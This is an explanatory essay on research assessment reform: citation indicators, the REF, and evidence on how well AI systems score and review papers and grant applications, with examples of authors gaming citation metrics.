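# Lessons from research assessment reform for AI systems that judge scientific work

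## How was research judged before AI, and why did reformers object?

Research assessment is the formal judgement of research quality to inform decisions such as whether to publish a paper, fund a project, promote a lecturer or raise a university's budget. Until a few years ago, evaluators used two main methods. In expert review, specialists in the field read the work and give their opinion. In bibliometrics, evaluators count publications and citations (references from one paper to an earlier one) and treat the counts as a sign of influence or quality. The use of citation counts has caused problems for several decades. Evaluators can now also ask a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to score a paper.

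Judging research is hard to avoid because money and posts are limited. Thelwall (2026), in *Large language models and responsible research evaluation*, observes that any way of sharing them out creates winners and losers. The stakes range from a hiring committee's choice among a handful of people to a national exercise that may affect the budget of every university in a country for years. Researchers also use their publications as evidence of competence when they apply for jobs or grants.

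### Expert review and the REF

The case for expert review is that each field sets its own standards, so the people who work in it are the natural judges of whether work meets them. They can also consider things that counts don't measure, such as whether a modest-looking study settled an old dispute.

Expert review has well-known faults too. Experts disagree, and some favour their own field, approach, country or friends. Thelwall cites evidence that grant reviewers respond partly to how an application makes them feel. Good reviewers are also scarce and expensive. A country with a small research system may have to pay reviewers abroad, who know less about local conditions.

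The UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF) is expert review on a national scale. The country's four higher education funding bodies ran it in 2014 and 2021 and will run it again in 2029. They use the results to help decide how to divide around £2 billion a year between universities, according to REF 2029 (2025), the team in charge of the next round. Universities submit work in 34 subject areas, each with its own sub-panel of experts, and four main panels oversee the sub-panels. In 2029, research outputs (such as articles, books, software and performances) will make up 55% of the result, case studies of the effect of research outside universities 25%, and the institution's strategy, people and research environment 20%. A separate guide to outputs from REF 2029 (2025) sets the number of outputs a department submits at 2.5 for each full-time-equivalent researcher, so a department gains little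 from quantity alone.

Panels judge outputs for originality, significance and rigour. REF 2021's *Panel criteria and working methods* (2019) defines originality as the extent to which the work adds something important and innovative to knowledge in its field. Significance is the work's influence, or capacity for influence, on scholarly thought, policy or practice. Rigour covers the coherence and integrity of the argument and the soundness of its concepts, sources and methods. The panels award four stars to world-leading work, three to internationally excellent work, two to work that merits international recognition and one to work that merits national recognition. These labels describe quality rather than geographic scope, so a study of a single English parish can earn four stars. The published result for each submission is a profile, such as 30% four-star, 50% three-star, 15% two-star and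 5% one-star. In 2021 the main panels described the star levels differently. REF 2029 (2026) announced in November that all four main panels had agreed on shared criteria and quality definitions for the first time.

Thelwall puts the total cost of the assessment at £471 million, or about £7,000 per researcher, and considers it reasonable because the results direct some £15 billion. Expert review accounted for only £24 million of the total, about 5%, so a machine that replaced the expert readers and left everything else in place would save little.

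### Two citation indicators

An indicator is a number that tends to vary with something nobody can measure directly, as citations vary with influence. The most familiar one for journals is the Journal Impact Factor, which the data company Clarivate publishes every year. The formula for 2025, from Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026), is:

Impact Factor = (citations in 2025 to anything the journal published in 2023 and 2024) ÷ (number of articles and reviews the journal published in 2023 and 2024)

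In Clarivate's example, a small journal with 10 articles and reviews and 8 citations has an Impact Factor of 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8, and a larger journal with 1,015 items and 4,806 citations has one of 4.7. The calculation counts citations to editorials and letters but leaves the editorials and letters themselves out of the number of items. A few citations can also noticeably change a small journal's score. Clarivate now excludes citations to and from retracted papers, and losing two such citations lowers the small journal's score from 1.0 to 0.8, while losing four leaves the larger journal's at 4.7.

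In *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output* (2005), the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index as a single number for each researcher that anyone with access to a citation database could find quickly. A researcher has index h if h of their papers have at least h citations each and the rest have no more than h each. If the papers are ranked from most to least cited and c(k) is the number of citations of the kth paper, the h-index is the largest k for which c(k) ≥ k.

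Suppose a researcher has six papers with 25, 12, 7, 4, 3 and 1 citations. Four papers have at least 4 citations each, but fewer than five have at least 5, so h = 4. If the first paper had 2,500 citations instead of 25, h would still be 4. Hirsch saw this partly as a strength, because one highly cited paper with many co-authors cannot inflate the index. But he conceded that it undervalues an author with a few seminal papers and little else.

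### Why the numbers spread

Evaluators used metrics partly because they were quick. Anyone can look up an Impact Factor in a minute, and a committee member who has 250 applications to sift, or who doesn't know the applicant's subject, may have little else to go on. Metrics also seemed to offer a way to avoid relying on personal judgement. Hirsch argued that different people will evaluate the large amount of information in a publication record by different criteria, and that scarce resources make some quantification necessary even if it is "potentially distasteful".

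Thelwall reports that citation-based indicators correlate positively with research quality in most fields. They can also help when experts disagree, and they offer some check on favouritism.

But evaluators can easily use a number for purposes it was not designed for. Eugene Garfield and Irving Sher developed the Impact Factor to help choose journals for a citation index. *The Rise and Rise of Citation Analysis* describes how evaluators applied the h-index to journals, research projects and research groups as well as to individuals. Hirsch's own paper on the h-index suggests values for American research universities of roughly 10 to 12 for tenure (a permanent post) and 18 for a full professorship. It also warns that a single number gives only a rough picture of a person and that evaluators should consider many other factors, especially in tenure decisions, but a university can copy the thresholds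 into its rules far more easily than it can copy this warning.

### What reformers objected to

The first complaint was gaming, which means raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure. Where universities reward the number of articles, academics may divide their work into smaller, weaker articles and write fewer books. Where they reward citations, authors can cite themselves, editors and reviewers can press authors for citations, and some groups form citation cartels, whose members cite one another far more than the content of their work explains. The researcher in the example above, with an h-index of 4, could reach 5 with only three more citations, one to the fourth paper and two to the fifth. Hirsch foresaw that anyone determined to raise the index would target papers just short of the citations needed, though he expected self-citation to distort h much less than it distorts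 a total count.

Goodhart's law is the general form of this complaint. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart argued, in the context of monetary policy, that an indicator becomes less reliable once people gain by moving it. Citations are a fair guide to influence as long as most authors cite a paper because they have used it. Once a citation helps someone get a job or a grant, authors have other reasons to cite, and the same count implies less influence than before. This can happen without cheating. A researcher who moves from a neglected topic to a fashionable one because papers there collect more citations is doing honest work, but still weakens the link between the count and the quality of the research.

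Reformers also objected that the numbers favoured some fields. Researchers in some subjects write more papers, with longer reference lists, than researchers in others. The highest h-index Hirsch found among physicists was 110, while the ten life scientists at the top of a list of highly cited researchers had values from 120 to 191. Among new members of the US National Academy of Sciences in 2005, the average was 57 in the biological and biomedical sciences and 44 in physics and astronomy. A committee that compared a biologist with a physicist by h-index alone would tend to prefer the biologist for reasons unconnected with merit.

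Field normalisation, which divides a paper's citations by the average for its field and year, removes much of the difference in citation rates between fields. Thelwall points out that it doesn't correct for differences between popular and unpopular specialties within a field. Research of local interest is probably also at a disadvantage, because a study of one country's law has fewer potential readers abroad than a study of international law. Thelwall knows of no direct test of this.

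A third objection concerned the use of journal-level numbers on individual researchers' CVs. If a small journal had an Impact Factor of 0.8 from eight citations to ten papers, all eight might belong to one paper, yet the researchers who wrote the other nine could claim the same 0.8. REF 2021 barred its sub-panels from using Impact Factors or any ranking of journals to assess an output. Some panels consulted citation data for the outputs themselves, as one sign of academic significance.

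Balboa, Gadd and colleagues (2024), in *Research Assessment, Scientometrics, and Qualitative v. Quantitative Measures*, blame the misuse of indicators for wider damage, including burnout and paper mills, which sell fabricated papers. They call these effects well documented but give no figures. Pressure to publish would also exist under other forms of assessment. The field differences and the flaw in journal averages are easier to establish because they follow from the arithmetic.

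### Bias and noise

A score can be wrong because of noise or bias. Noise makes some scores too high and others too low, so averaging reduces it. Averaging does not reduce bias, which is error that consistently favours or harms a group.

Suppose a method's score for a paper is typically one star too high or too low on the REF's scale, and its errors on different papers are independent. The typical error in an average over n papers is then 1/√n stars, which is half a star for 4 papers and a tenth of a star for 100. If the method also gives every paper in one field 0.3 stars too few, that bias lowers the field's average by 0.3 stars, however many papers are included.

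This explains why reformers object most strongly to indicators for individuals. One person has few papers, so a lot of noise remains. Most of it cancels out across a whole country's output, and Balboa and colleagues accept that citation statistics are far less problematic there, though still imperfect. Bias needs separate attention at every level. Thelwall adds that the most accurate method overall may still be unacceptable if it consistently underrates groups such as women or applied researchers.

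### The reform initiatives and their critics

Objections of this kind led to several initiatives, of which four are the best known:

- The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA, 2012), whose signatories reject journal-level indicators as a way to judge individual papers and researchers.
- The Leiden Manifesto (2015), ten principles for the responsible use of indicators.
- *The Metric Tide* (2015), the report of a UK review of indicators in research assessment.
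- The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA, 2022), whose members undertake to rely mainly on expert judgement, with indicators in support.

Some specialists in bibliometrics thought the reformers went too far. In 2023 scholars at the University of Granada accused DORA and CoARA of "bibliometric denialism". Daraio, Glänzel and Gorraiz (2025), in *A Responsible Framework for an Appropriate Bibliometric-Based Research Assessment*, argue that reformers should target the inappropriate use of indicators, not the indicators themselves. They say much of the criticism comes from the assessment of individuals, where bibliometricians had already acknowledged the problems. They also think expert review becomes less suitable as the unit being assessed grows from a person to a country.

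Balboa and colleagues, who write for CoARA's board, accept much of this. They agree that indicators have a place and that expert review alone would not work for whole countries. But they think indicators used to assess countries often spread to decisions about individual researchers. They argue that if enough reward at the top depends on citations, for instance through world university rankings, citations soon appear in promotion criteria. If they are right, the people who compile an indicator cannot prevent its careless use at lower levels just by using it carefully themselves.

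### How a language model scores a paper

A large language model has learned patterns from a very large body of text and produces new text piece by piece; further training makes it follow requests. To get a quality score from it, an evaluator writes instructions, called a prompt, that describe the scale and the criteria, which may be the REF's originality, significance and rigour. The evaluator then adds the paper, or only its title and abstract, which is easier under some countries' copyright law. The model returns a score, with reasons if the evaluator asks for them. Because the output is usually partly random, the same request may yield a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next, so the evaluator repeats it, perhaps five times, and averages the scores. The evaluator then ranks the papers by their averages. If three papers average 3.6, 3.2 and 3.0, the useful information is their order. Thelwall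 warns that the scores mean little individually, and a 3.2 from a model may not correspond to a 3.2 from a REF panel.

Repeated runs reduce the noise in one model's answers but don't correct a tendency that the model shows on every run, and a different model or prompt may give quite different scores. A model with only the title and abstract depends on the authors' account of their study and cannot check a proof or a statistical method. In Thelwall's view, a language model guesses at the quality of research from patterns in text and does not evaluate it. Citations have a more direct, if partial, connection to the progress of research, because at least some of them record that another researcher used the work.

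## Where do AI systems judge scientific work, and how well do they match experts?

The largest official use of AI reviewers so far was at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, which review full papers like journals do. AAAI-26 received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and needed over 28,000 committee members to review them and oversee the process.

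### The AAAI-26 pilot

Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe the system they built for the conference. Simply asking a language model to review a paper gives poor results, so they split the work into steps:

1. Software converted each paper from PDF into text, and the model received both versions.
2. The model examined the paper in five stages, which covered its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. For evaluations and correctness it could run short computer programs to test mathematics and code. For significance it could search the web for earlier work.
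3. The model combined its findings into a draft review, checked the draft for unsupported claims, missing details and inconsistencies with the paper, and revised it.
4. A further automatic check flagged possible problems, such as a review that revealed who the authors were, and a person inspected them.

The team inspected the output for the first 30% of papers by hand before running the rest. The system took less than a day to review all 22,977 papers that entered full review, and cost under $1 a paper. OpenAI, a sponsor of the conference, donated the computing credits.

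Each paper received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human reviews. The AI review contained no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewer. Senior committee members could read it when deciding which papers would advance to a second phase. Authors whose papers advanced could reply to it.

The team also surveyed authors and committee members, who rated statements about individual reviews on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They received 5,834 responses, 2,009 of them about AI reviews. On average, respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The gaps included 0.67 points for finding technical errors, 0.61 for raising points the respondent had not considered, 0.54 for suggesting improvements to the presentation, 0.49 for suggesting improvements to the research design and 0.48 for thoroughness. Human reviews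 did better on the other three criteria, as respondents thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (a gap of 0.38), contain technical errors (0.22) and include wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

Overall, 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

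These ratings come from people who chose to answer and who knew which reviews the AI system wrote. The responses about AI reviews cover at most 9% of the papers. Authors were more favourable than committee members, perhaps partly because a review without a score can do only limited harm to a paper. Biswas and colleagues also ran a test that depends less on opinion. They planted errors in published papers, and their system caught significantly more of them than a language model that was simply asked for a review. The pilot is good evidence that AI reviewers can produce useful comments cheaply, but it doesn't test whether they can rank papers, because the system gave no scores.

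### Use by reviewers, publishers and funders

Many reviewers use AI without any arrangement by the organisers. At the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large AI conference, 19,490 papers received 75,800 reviews. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) report in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that detection software classified 15,899 of these reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. This is an estimate, because such software makes mistakes. ICLR allowed reviewers to write with the help of language models, so these reviewers may not have broken any rules.

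Reviewers outside computer science use AI too. Scalene, a newsletter about peer review, describes an analysis of the management journal *Organization Science* in which nearly 40% of reviews contained some AI-generated text. That figure can include reviews that people wrote themselves and then had a chatbot improve in parts, so it isn't comparable with the 21% at ICLR. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey, reported in *Nature*, in which more than half of researchers said they used AI tools during peer review.

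Publishers are working on official tools. In October 2026, Springer Nature, one of the largest academic publishers, and Google DeepMind announced that they would jointly develop an AI assistant for peer review. According to Times Higher Education's *Google DeepMind and Springer Nature to create AI peer review tool* (2026), the assistant is still in development, and the companies expect it to ease the strain of growing submission numbers.

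Research funders face a similar strain. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public funder, allocates over £8 billion a year. The number of grants it funds has halved in seven years while applications have risen by more than 80%, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. That means more than three times as many applications per grant. In *The challenges of grant assessment reform*, Salmon (2026) notes that some people blame AI, which makes applications easier to write, but that tighter budgets have also put researchers under more pressure to win particular grants.

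The most tempting use of AI for a funder in this position is triage, removing the weakest applications early so that experts have fewer to read. The Spanish foundation "la Caixa" uses language models to pick out applications that are unlikely to succeed, and human reviewers then quickly check whether the models made mistakes, according to *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026).

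CRANE, a British network that UKRI supports, used AI to reject half of the proposals in a cybersecurity funding call before anyone had read them, as Times Higher Education reported in *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Academics protested, and within two weeks of that report CRANE promised to reassess every application, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

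UKRI's plans are more cautious. On 10 September 2026 it announced eight changes to grant assessment, one of which is to explore AI-assisted assessment. It will first compare what AI would have concluded about past applications with the decisions people made. UKRI has also put about £200,000 into a research project that tests AI in four roles. The Open University's Knowledge Media Institute lists them in *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat*: triage, a third reviewer, a "meta-reviewer" that combines the opinions of others, and a group of specialist agents that each score one criterion, such as originality.

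### Scores for journal articles

Most accuracy tests compare an AI judge's ranking with an expert ranking and report a rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Researchers mostly ignore the scores themselves because language models tend to give similar scores to everything, usually generous ones.

Some models rate papers more generously than others. Li and colleagues had 12 models rate 898 papers from three AI conferences on ten-point scales. Most models gave higher ratings than the human reviewers did. The largest average gap was 2.4 points, for Meta's Llama 3.3 at one conference. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rated papers about half a point lower than the humans did at two of the three conferences. A conference with a fixed pass mark would therefore accept very different numbers of papers depending on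 which model it used.

Two experts assessed each journal article in REF 2021, but the organisers deleted the scores of individual articles and published only the profile for each submission, which is roughly a department. Researchers have therefore had to use each department's average score as a proxy for the score of every article it submitted, as Thelwall and Mohammadi (2026) explain in *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles*. If a department's profile is 90% four-star and 10% three-star, each of its articles counts as 3.9.

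Using departmental average scores as a proxy for experts' scores of individual articles generally lowers the correlation with an AI judge's scores. If differences between departments account for 10% of the variation in a field's article scores, and differences within departments for the other 90%, an AI judge that reproduced every expert score exactly would have a correlation of only √0.10, or about 0.32, with the departmental averages. A modest correlation is therefore compatible with good judgement of individual articles.

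Using departmental averages as a proxy can also overstate an AI judge's accuracy. A model might respond to the writing style or favoured methods of strong departments and score all their articles highly. It would then match the departmental averages well even if it could not tell a department's best article from its worst.

Thelwall and Mohammadi report that, in earlier studies using this proxy, scores from ChatGPT 4o and the smaller 4o-mini correlated with expert judgement more strongly than citation-based indicators did in most fields. They tested smaller models on 2,780 articles in six medical and life-science fields. As a second standard, Thelwall scored every article himself, though he is not an expert in any of the fields. Medium-sized models did about as well as ChatGPT 4o-mini. Averaging scores from several runs helped in every case, but models that reason step by step before answering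 had no clear advantage.

In *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026) used ratings of individual articles instead of the proxy. The University of Sheffield's Information School had two colleagues review each of 58 articles in preparation for the REF, and a team of senior staff decided the ratings. Three models, all available by early 2025, scored each article 30 times, and their average scores correlated moderately with the school's ratings.

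The correlation was moderate whether a model had the full text or only the title and abstract. Langfeldt and colleagues conclude that the models offer "a guess rather than an evaluation". The written reviews support this, since the human reviewers were more specific and drew on knowledge of the field, whereas ChatGPT was general and repetitive. The conclusion is fair for these models and prompts, although 58 articles from one department is a small sample. It may not hold for a system such as AAAI's, which can run code and look up earlier work.

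AI judges have come closest to REF scores on research environment statements, which each department or similar unit submitted for REF 2021 to describe matters such as staff development, income and facilities. Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd (2025), in *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?*, had ChatGPT 4o-mini score 1,872 of these statements. The rank correlation with the panels' scores was above 0.6 in 27 of the 34 subject areas, though it was weak or not significant in Classics and Clinical Medicine. In one subject area with 58 statements, the correlation was 0.82 for ChatGPT 5 and 0.67 for 4o-mini. Results from older models may therefore be a poor guide to how newer ones perform.

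The task also helps explain these high figures. REF publishes an environment score for every submission, so no proxy was needed. The panels, like the model, judged a written description. Panels in the 2014 exercise complained that they could hardly tell a good research environment from good writing about one, and a model that rewards good writing will agree with panels that did the same. Kousha and colleagues still consider these correlations too weak to justify handing the whole task to AI.

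### Scores for grant applications

Tests on grant applications are rarer because funders keep reviewers' scores and unsuccessful applications confidential. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) tested several models on 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994, which had become public through a freedom of information request. The models' average rank correlation with the experts' average scores was 0.22. Google's Gemma 3 27B had the highest correlation, 0.33, when it was given only titles and summaries. Its correlation fell to 0.24 with the full texts.

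In September 2026 the UKRI-funded project published the first test on recent applications for general research grants. Thelwall and colleagues used 2,267 applications submitted in 2023 to two UKRI councils, one for the social sciences and one for engineering and the physical sciences. At these councils, independent reviewers first score each application from 1 to 6. Panel members then read the reviews and score the shortlisted applications themselves.

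UKRI required the team to work offline on its secure system, so they could test only small and medium-sized downloadable models. Gemma 3 27B was again the best. The team averaged its scores for each application over ten differently worded prompts. The table gives the rank correlations, averaged over four funding calls.

| Rank correlation between | Reviewers | Panel members |
|---|---|---|
| AI score and the experts' average score | 0.26 | 0.17 |
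| AI score and one expert's score | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Two experts' scores | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The model agrees with a single reviewer slightly less well (0.19) than another human reviewer does (0.24). Its agreement with the average of several reviewers is higher (0.26), but an average contains less noise than one reviewer's score, so anything that tracks quality at all will match it better. The 0.26 figure therefore doesn't show that the model agrees with reviewers better than they agree with one another.

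Because reviewers agree so little, even an excellent judge would score poorly on this test. Suppose that two reviewers judge the same underlying quality and make independent errors of similar size. A correlation of 0.24 between their scores then implies that each reviewer's scores have a correlation of √0.24, or about 0.49, with that quality. A perfect judge would also have a correlation of only 0.49 with a single reviewer. On these assumptions, the model's 0.19 corresponds to a correlation of 0.19 ÷ 0.49, or about 0.39, with quality, which is lower than one reviewer's 0.49 but still informative. "Quality" here means whatever reviewers tend to agree on, including any prejudice they share.

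The model looks much weaker than the panel members, at 0.14 against 0.38. But the panel members had seen the same reviews before scoring, which probably brought their scores closer together, and the model did not have these reviews. It was also given only two sections of each application, on the vision and the approach, and lacked information on costs and much of what reviewers knew about the team. A larger model with the complete application might do better, but the study could not test this.

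Someone using the AI scores to choose the better of two applications would agree with the reviewers' average 57% to 61% of the time, depending on the call, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Thelwall and colleagues consider the scores too weak for the final panel stage. They suggest that AI might identify the weakest applications, replace one of several reviewers or flag cases where all the reviewers could be wrong.

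### The quality of written reviews

Authors often find the text of a review more useful than its score, and the strongest evidence for AI reviewers concerns the text. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with unusually good human ones. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a service based at Harvard University that pays experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. Experts wrote 134 reviews of the 124 papers in the study between 2019 and 2026. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the expert review they received as high or very high.

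Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed every paper under two conditions. In one, it had no tools and got only the paper and the human reviewers' instructions. In the other, it had a prompt written for an AI system and could search the web. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared the reviews, so that the judge and the AI reviewer came from different model families. Before comparing the reviews of a paper, it fixed the list of relevant topics, so that a review could not lose marks for ignoring figures if the paper had none. Former editors of major journals also judged a sample of the pairs of reviews, without knowing which reviews came from AI.

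GPT-5.5 preferred the AI reviews by wide margins on every criterion, and the former editors also preferred them. The AI reviews contained no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews. AI judges may favor AI-written text, so King and Worthington tested for this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. The editors' preference is more reassuring because it does not depend on any model's preferences.

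However, rapidPeer tells its reviewers to be comprehensive and helpful, and not to focus on whether a paper is good enough for a particular journal. The experiment therefore compared the quality of advice, and doesn't show that an AI reviewer would accept the right papers. King and Worthington also didn't measure whether authors improved their papers more after an AI review than after a human one.

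They cite two other recent comparisons, with opposite results. For 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points of substance than ChatGPT did. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which reviews were written by AI. They rated the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. These results may be compatible, because a clear, well-organised review that covers a narrow range of points could do badly in the first comparison and well in the second.

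*CMU Paper Reviewer*, a project that develops and tests AI reviewers, had expert scientists judge each point in a set of reviews. It reports that reviews from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched or beat those of the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. This is a demanding comparison because it uses the best of a paper's human reviewers, not a typical one. The project's developers call agreement between AI and human scores a shallow measure because it doesn't show whether the criticisms are useful.

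The tests support using recent models to write comments far more clearly than using them to give scores. This may be partly because of the models, since King and Worthington used a much more powerful one than the grants study could. The tasks also differ. An author can check a comment against the paper and ignore it if it is wrong, but nobody can check a score of 4 out of 6 in the same way.

### Predicting a conference's decisions

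Baumann and colleagues compared how well a paper's average human review score and its average AI review score predicted whether ICLR 2026 accepted it. They used the 8,015 submissions that had at least one human review and at least one AI-generated review.

They measured this with the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with a tie counting as half. Scores unrelated to the decision have an AUC of 0.5, and scores that put every accepted paper above every rejected one have an AUC of 1. The human scores had an AUC of 0.822, and the AI scores had an AUC of 0.710.

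The comparison favored the human scores in some ways. Decision-makers had read them, so the scores influenced the decisions they were then used to predict. Decision-makers also saw the AI-generated reviews, but may have given less weight to text that looked generic. Papers had almost four reviews on average, about one in five of them AI-generated, so the human average probably combined more reviews and was less noisy. The AI scores also came from whatever model and prompt each reviewer happened to use, so they don't show how well a carefully built system can do.

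In a separate experiment that avoids most of these problems, Baumann and colleagues had AI reviewers assess 60 ICLR papers under controlled conditions. They found a correlation of 0.15 between AI and human scores, compared with 0.49 between the scores of different AI reviewers. The models evidently share some standard that human reviewers do not, but the experiment cannot show whose standard is better.

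Predicting human decisions is a disputable test of an AI judge, even when the comparison is fair. Baumann and colleagues cite an experiment at the AI conference NeurIPS in 2021, which showed that whether a paper was accepted depended heavily on which reviewers it got. An AI judge that recognised good papers better than the committee did would sometimes disagree with the committee and lose marks for it, while sharing the committee's prejudices would gain it marks. Every correlation with expert scores has the same problem.

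Some tests do not rely on expert opinion. The AAAI team knew which errors they had planted, and King and Worthington could check the claims in a review against the paper. Such tests work well for mistakes but not for originality, which nobody can plant in a paper. Research outcomes are also an incomplete measure of quality. Thelwall and colleagues point out that a vaccine project may have been a reasonable bet even if unexpected side effects later ended it. Expert opinion remains the main standard available for originality and significance, and an AI judge's agreement with it is useful but incomplete evidence.

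### What a correlation means for one application

If a funder received 1,000 applications and AI scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the experts' average, as in the UK study, how many of the experts' favourites would the AI put near the bottom?

The answer requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. The usual one is that the two sets are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve. If both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the AI score equals 0.26 times the expert score plus an unrelated error with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.26²), or about 0.97. Applications in the experts' top fifth have expert scores above 0.84, with an average of 1.40. An application at that average has an expected AI score of 0.26 × 1.40 = 0.36. To fall into the AI's bottom fifth, it must score below −0.84, which is 1.21 below its expected score, or 1.25 standard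 deviations of the error. The chance of this is between 10% and 11%. A calculation over the whole top fifth gives 10.8%, and adjusting for 0.26 being a rank correlation changes this by less than half a percentage point.

So about 22 of the 200 applications that the experts ranked highest would be among the 200 that the AI judge ranked lowest, compared with 40 in a random draw. The funder would lose those 22 if it rejected the AI's lowest 200. Only about 62 of the experts' top 200 would be in the AI's top fifth. If the funder rejected the lower half of the AI ranking, it would lose about 71 of the experts' top 200. CRANE also rejected half of its applications, although its tool may have been more or less accurate than this.

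A single human reviewer would make similar mistakes. The correlation between two reviewers is 0.24, so about 11% of the applications in one reviewer's top fifth would be in the other's bottom fifth. The correlation between the AI score and a single reviewer is 0.19, which raises this to about 13%. This supports the suggestion that AI might replace one of several reviewers, but not rejecting applications on the AI score alone, since few funders would let one anonymous reviewer reject half of all applications.

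Specialists in bibliometrics also learned from citations that an indicator can correlate with quality across thousands of papers and still be a poor guide to any one of them. A large sample can obscure this. With 2,267 applications, Thelwall and colleagues could be confident that the correlation was above zero, but adding more applications would only have made their estimate of the correlation more precise, without making the score of any single application more accurate.

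Running the model more times doesn't solve the problem either. In the UK study, the correlation was 0.24 with five runs and only 0.26 with ten. Averages over many applications are more reliable, so a funder could reasonably use AI scores to compare the average strength of applications to two calls, provided the model wasn't biased towards either call. But these averages don't make the scores reliable enough for decisions about a single grant application or job candidate.

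An application's place in the AI ranking shows only how likely experts are to think highly of it. A funder can reasonably use that likelihood to decide which applications a person should look at first or check again, as "la Caixa" does before it rejects any. CRANE's original procedure treated it as a final judgment.

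## Will authors tailor papers to raise AI scores?

Authors already write with their judges in mind. They choose a journal, follow its conventions and cite people likely to review their papers. If AI scores start to affect publication, grants or jobs, some authors will look for ways to raise them. Researchers' and editors' reactions to publication and citation counts give some idea of what to expect.

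### Publication counts in Australia

In the 1990s the Australian government distributed part of its university funding by a formula that counted publications and paid little attention to their quality. In 2003 the bibliometrics researcher Linda Butler found that Australia's share of the papers in a major citation index had risen by about 25% in a decade. Much of the growth was in weaker journals, and Australia's citation impact had fallen relative to other countries. She thought universities had passed the incentive on to their staff, who responded by publishing more papers that had less influence.

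In 2017 Peter van den Besselaar, Ulf Heyman and Ulf Sandström repeated the analysis with longer data series and concluded nearly the opposite, that output and impact had both improved. Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli note in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior* (2021) that the critics faulted Butler for focusing too little on the impact of the research. Several other specialists joined the debate. It is hard to settle because a project can take years to produce a paper and the paper takes more years to collect citations, so analysts can disagree about when a policy's effects should appear.

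Both sides accept that Australian researchers published more, but it is much less certain whether the quality of their research suffered. With AI scores, we can likewise ask whether authors will work to raise them and whether that will harm science, since the first could happen without the second.

### Self-citation in Italy

A 2010 law in Italy required anyone who wanted to become an associate or full professor to obtain national accreditation. In the sciences and engineering, the national assessment agency set thresholds for a candidate's article count, citation count and h-index. At first each threshold was the median among people who already held the rank, and candidates normally had to beat two of the three before a committee would decide on their case. The agency counted self-citations, so researchers could raise two of their three numbers by citing themselves.

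Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for the effect in data on 11 countries from 2000 to 2016. They calculated what they called each country's inwardness:

Inwardness = (citations to the country's papers from papers with an author in the same country ÷ all citations to the country's papers) × 100

Italy's inwardness, a measure of how much the country's papers are cited from within the country, was 20.62 in 2000. It rises when authors cite themselves, and also when compatriots agree to cite one another, which is hard to spot in one person's record. Most citations within a country are ordinary, so Baccini and colleagues looked for unusual changes over time. Inwardness rose slowly in all 11 countries and their order stayed almost the same, but Italy's trend changed after the new rules. International collaboration can also raise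 inwardness, because a citation from a French paper to a French-Italian one counts as domestic for both countries. But Italy collaborated abroad less than the other European countries compared. Baccini and colleagues concluded that strategic citation had most likely become widespread.

In *The false myth of the rise in self-citations*, D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019) objected that Italian research had a strong citation record and that data without self-citations were available for more than 100,000 leading scientists. They quoted John Ioannidis, who led the work on those data. Ioannidis thought the effect was not extreme and might be due to chance or a minority of researchers.

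Abramo and colleagues had data on more than 15,000 individual professors, so they could see who was responsible, which is impossible with a figure for a whole country. They counted a self-citation only when the same person had written both papers. Self-citation rates had risen by 9.5% on average since accreditation began, after allowing for differences in the number of papers, co-authors, international partners and degree of specialisation. The rise occurred in every discipline and at every rank, with very few extreme cases, so it is unlikely to be due to chance or a small group of offenders. It also varied with how much a professor stood to gain from accreditation, which a worldwide change in citation habits would not explain.

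Abramo and colleagues caution that some of these citations may be legitimate. An author who knows that citations matter may credit their own earlier work more carefully. The Italian evidence is therefore better evidence of a modest, widespread response to the incentive than of mass cheating.

### Editors who ask for citations

Journal editors can influence what many authors cite because they decide what to publish. Curt Rice (2012) quotes a letter from an editor of *Leukemia* to an author whose paper was about to be accepted. "You cite Leukemia once in 42 references," the editor wrote, and asked for more citations to the journal.

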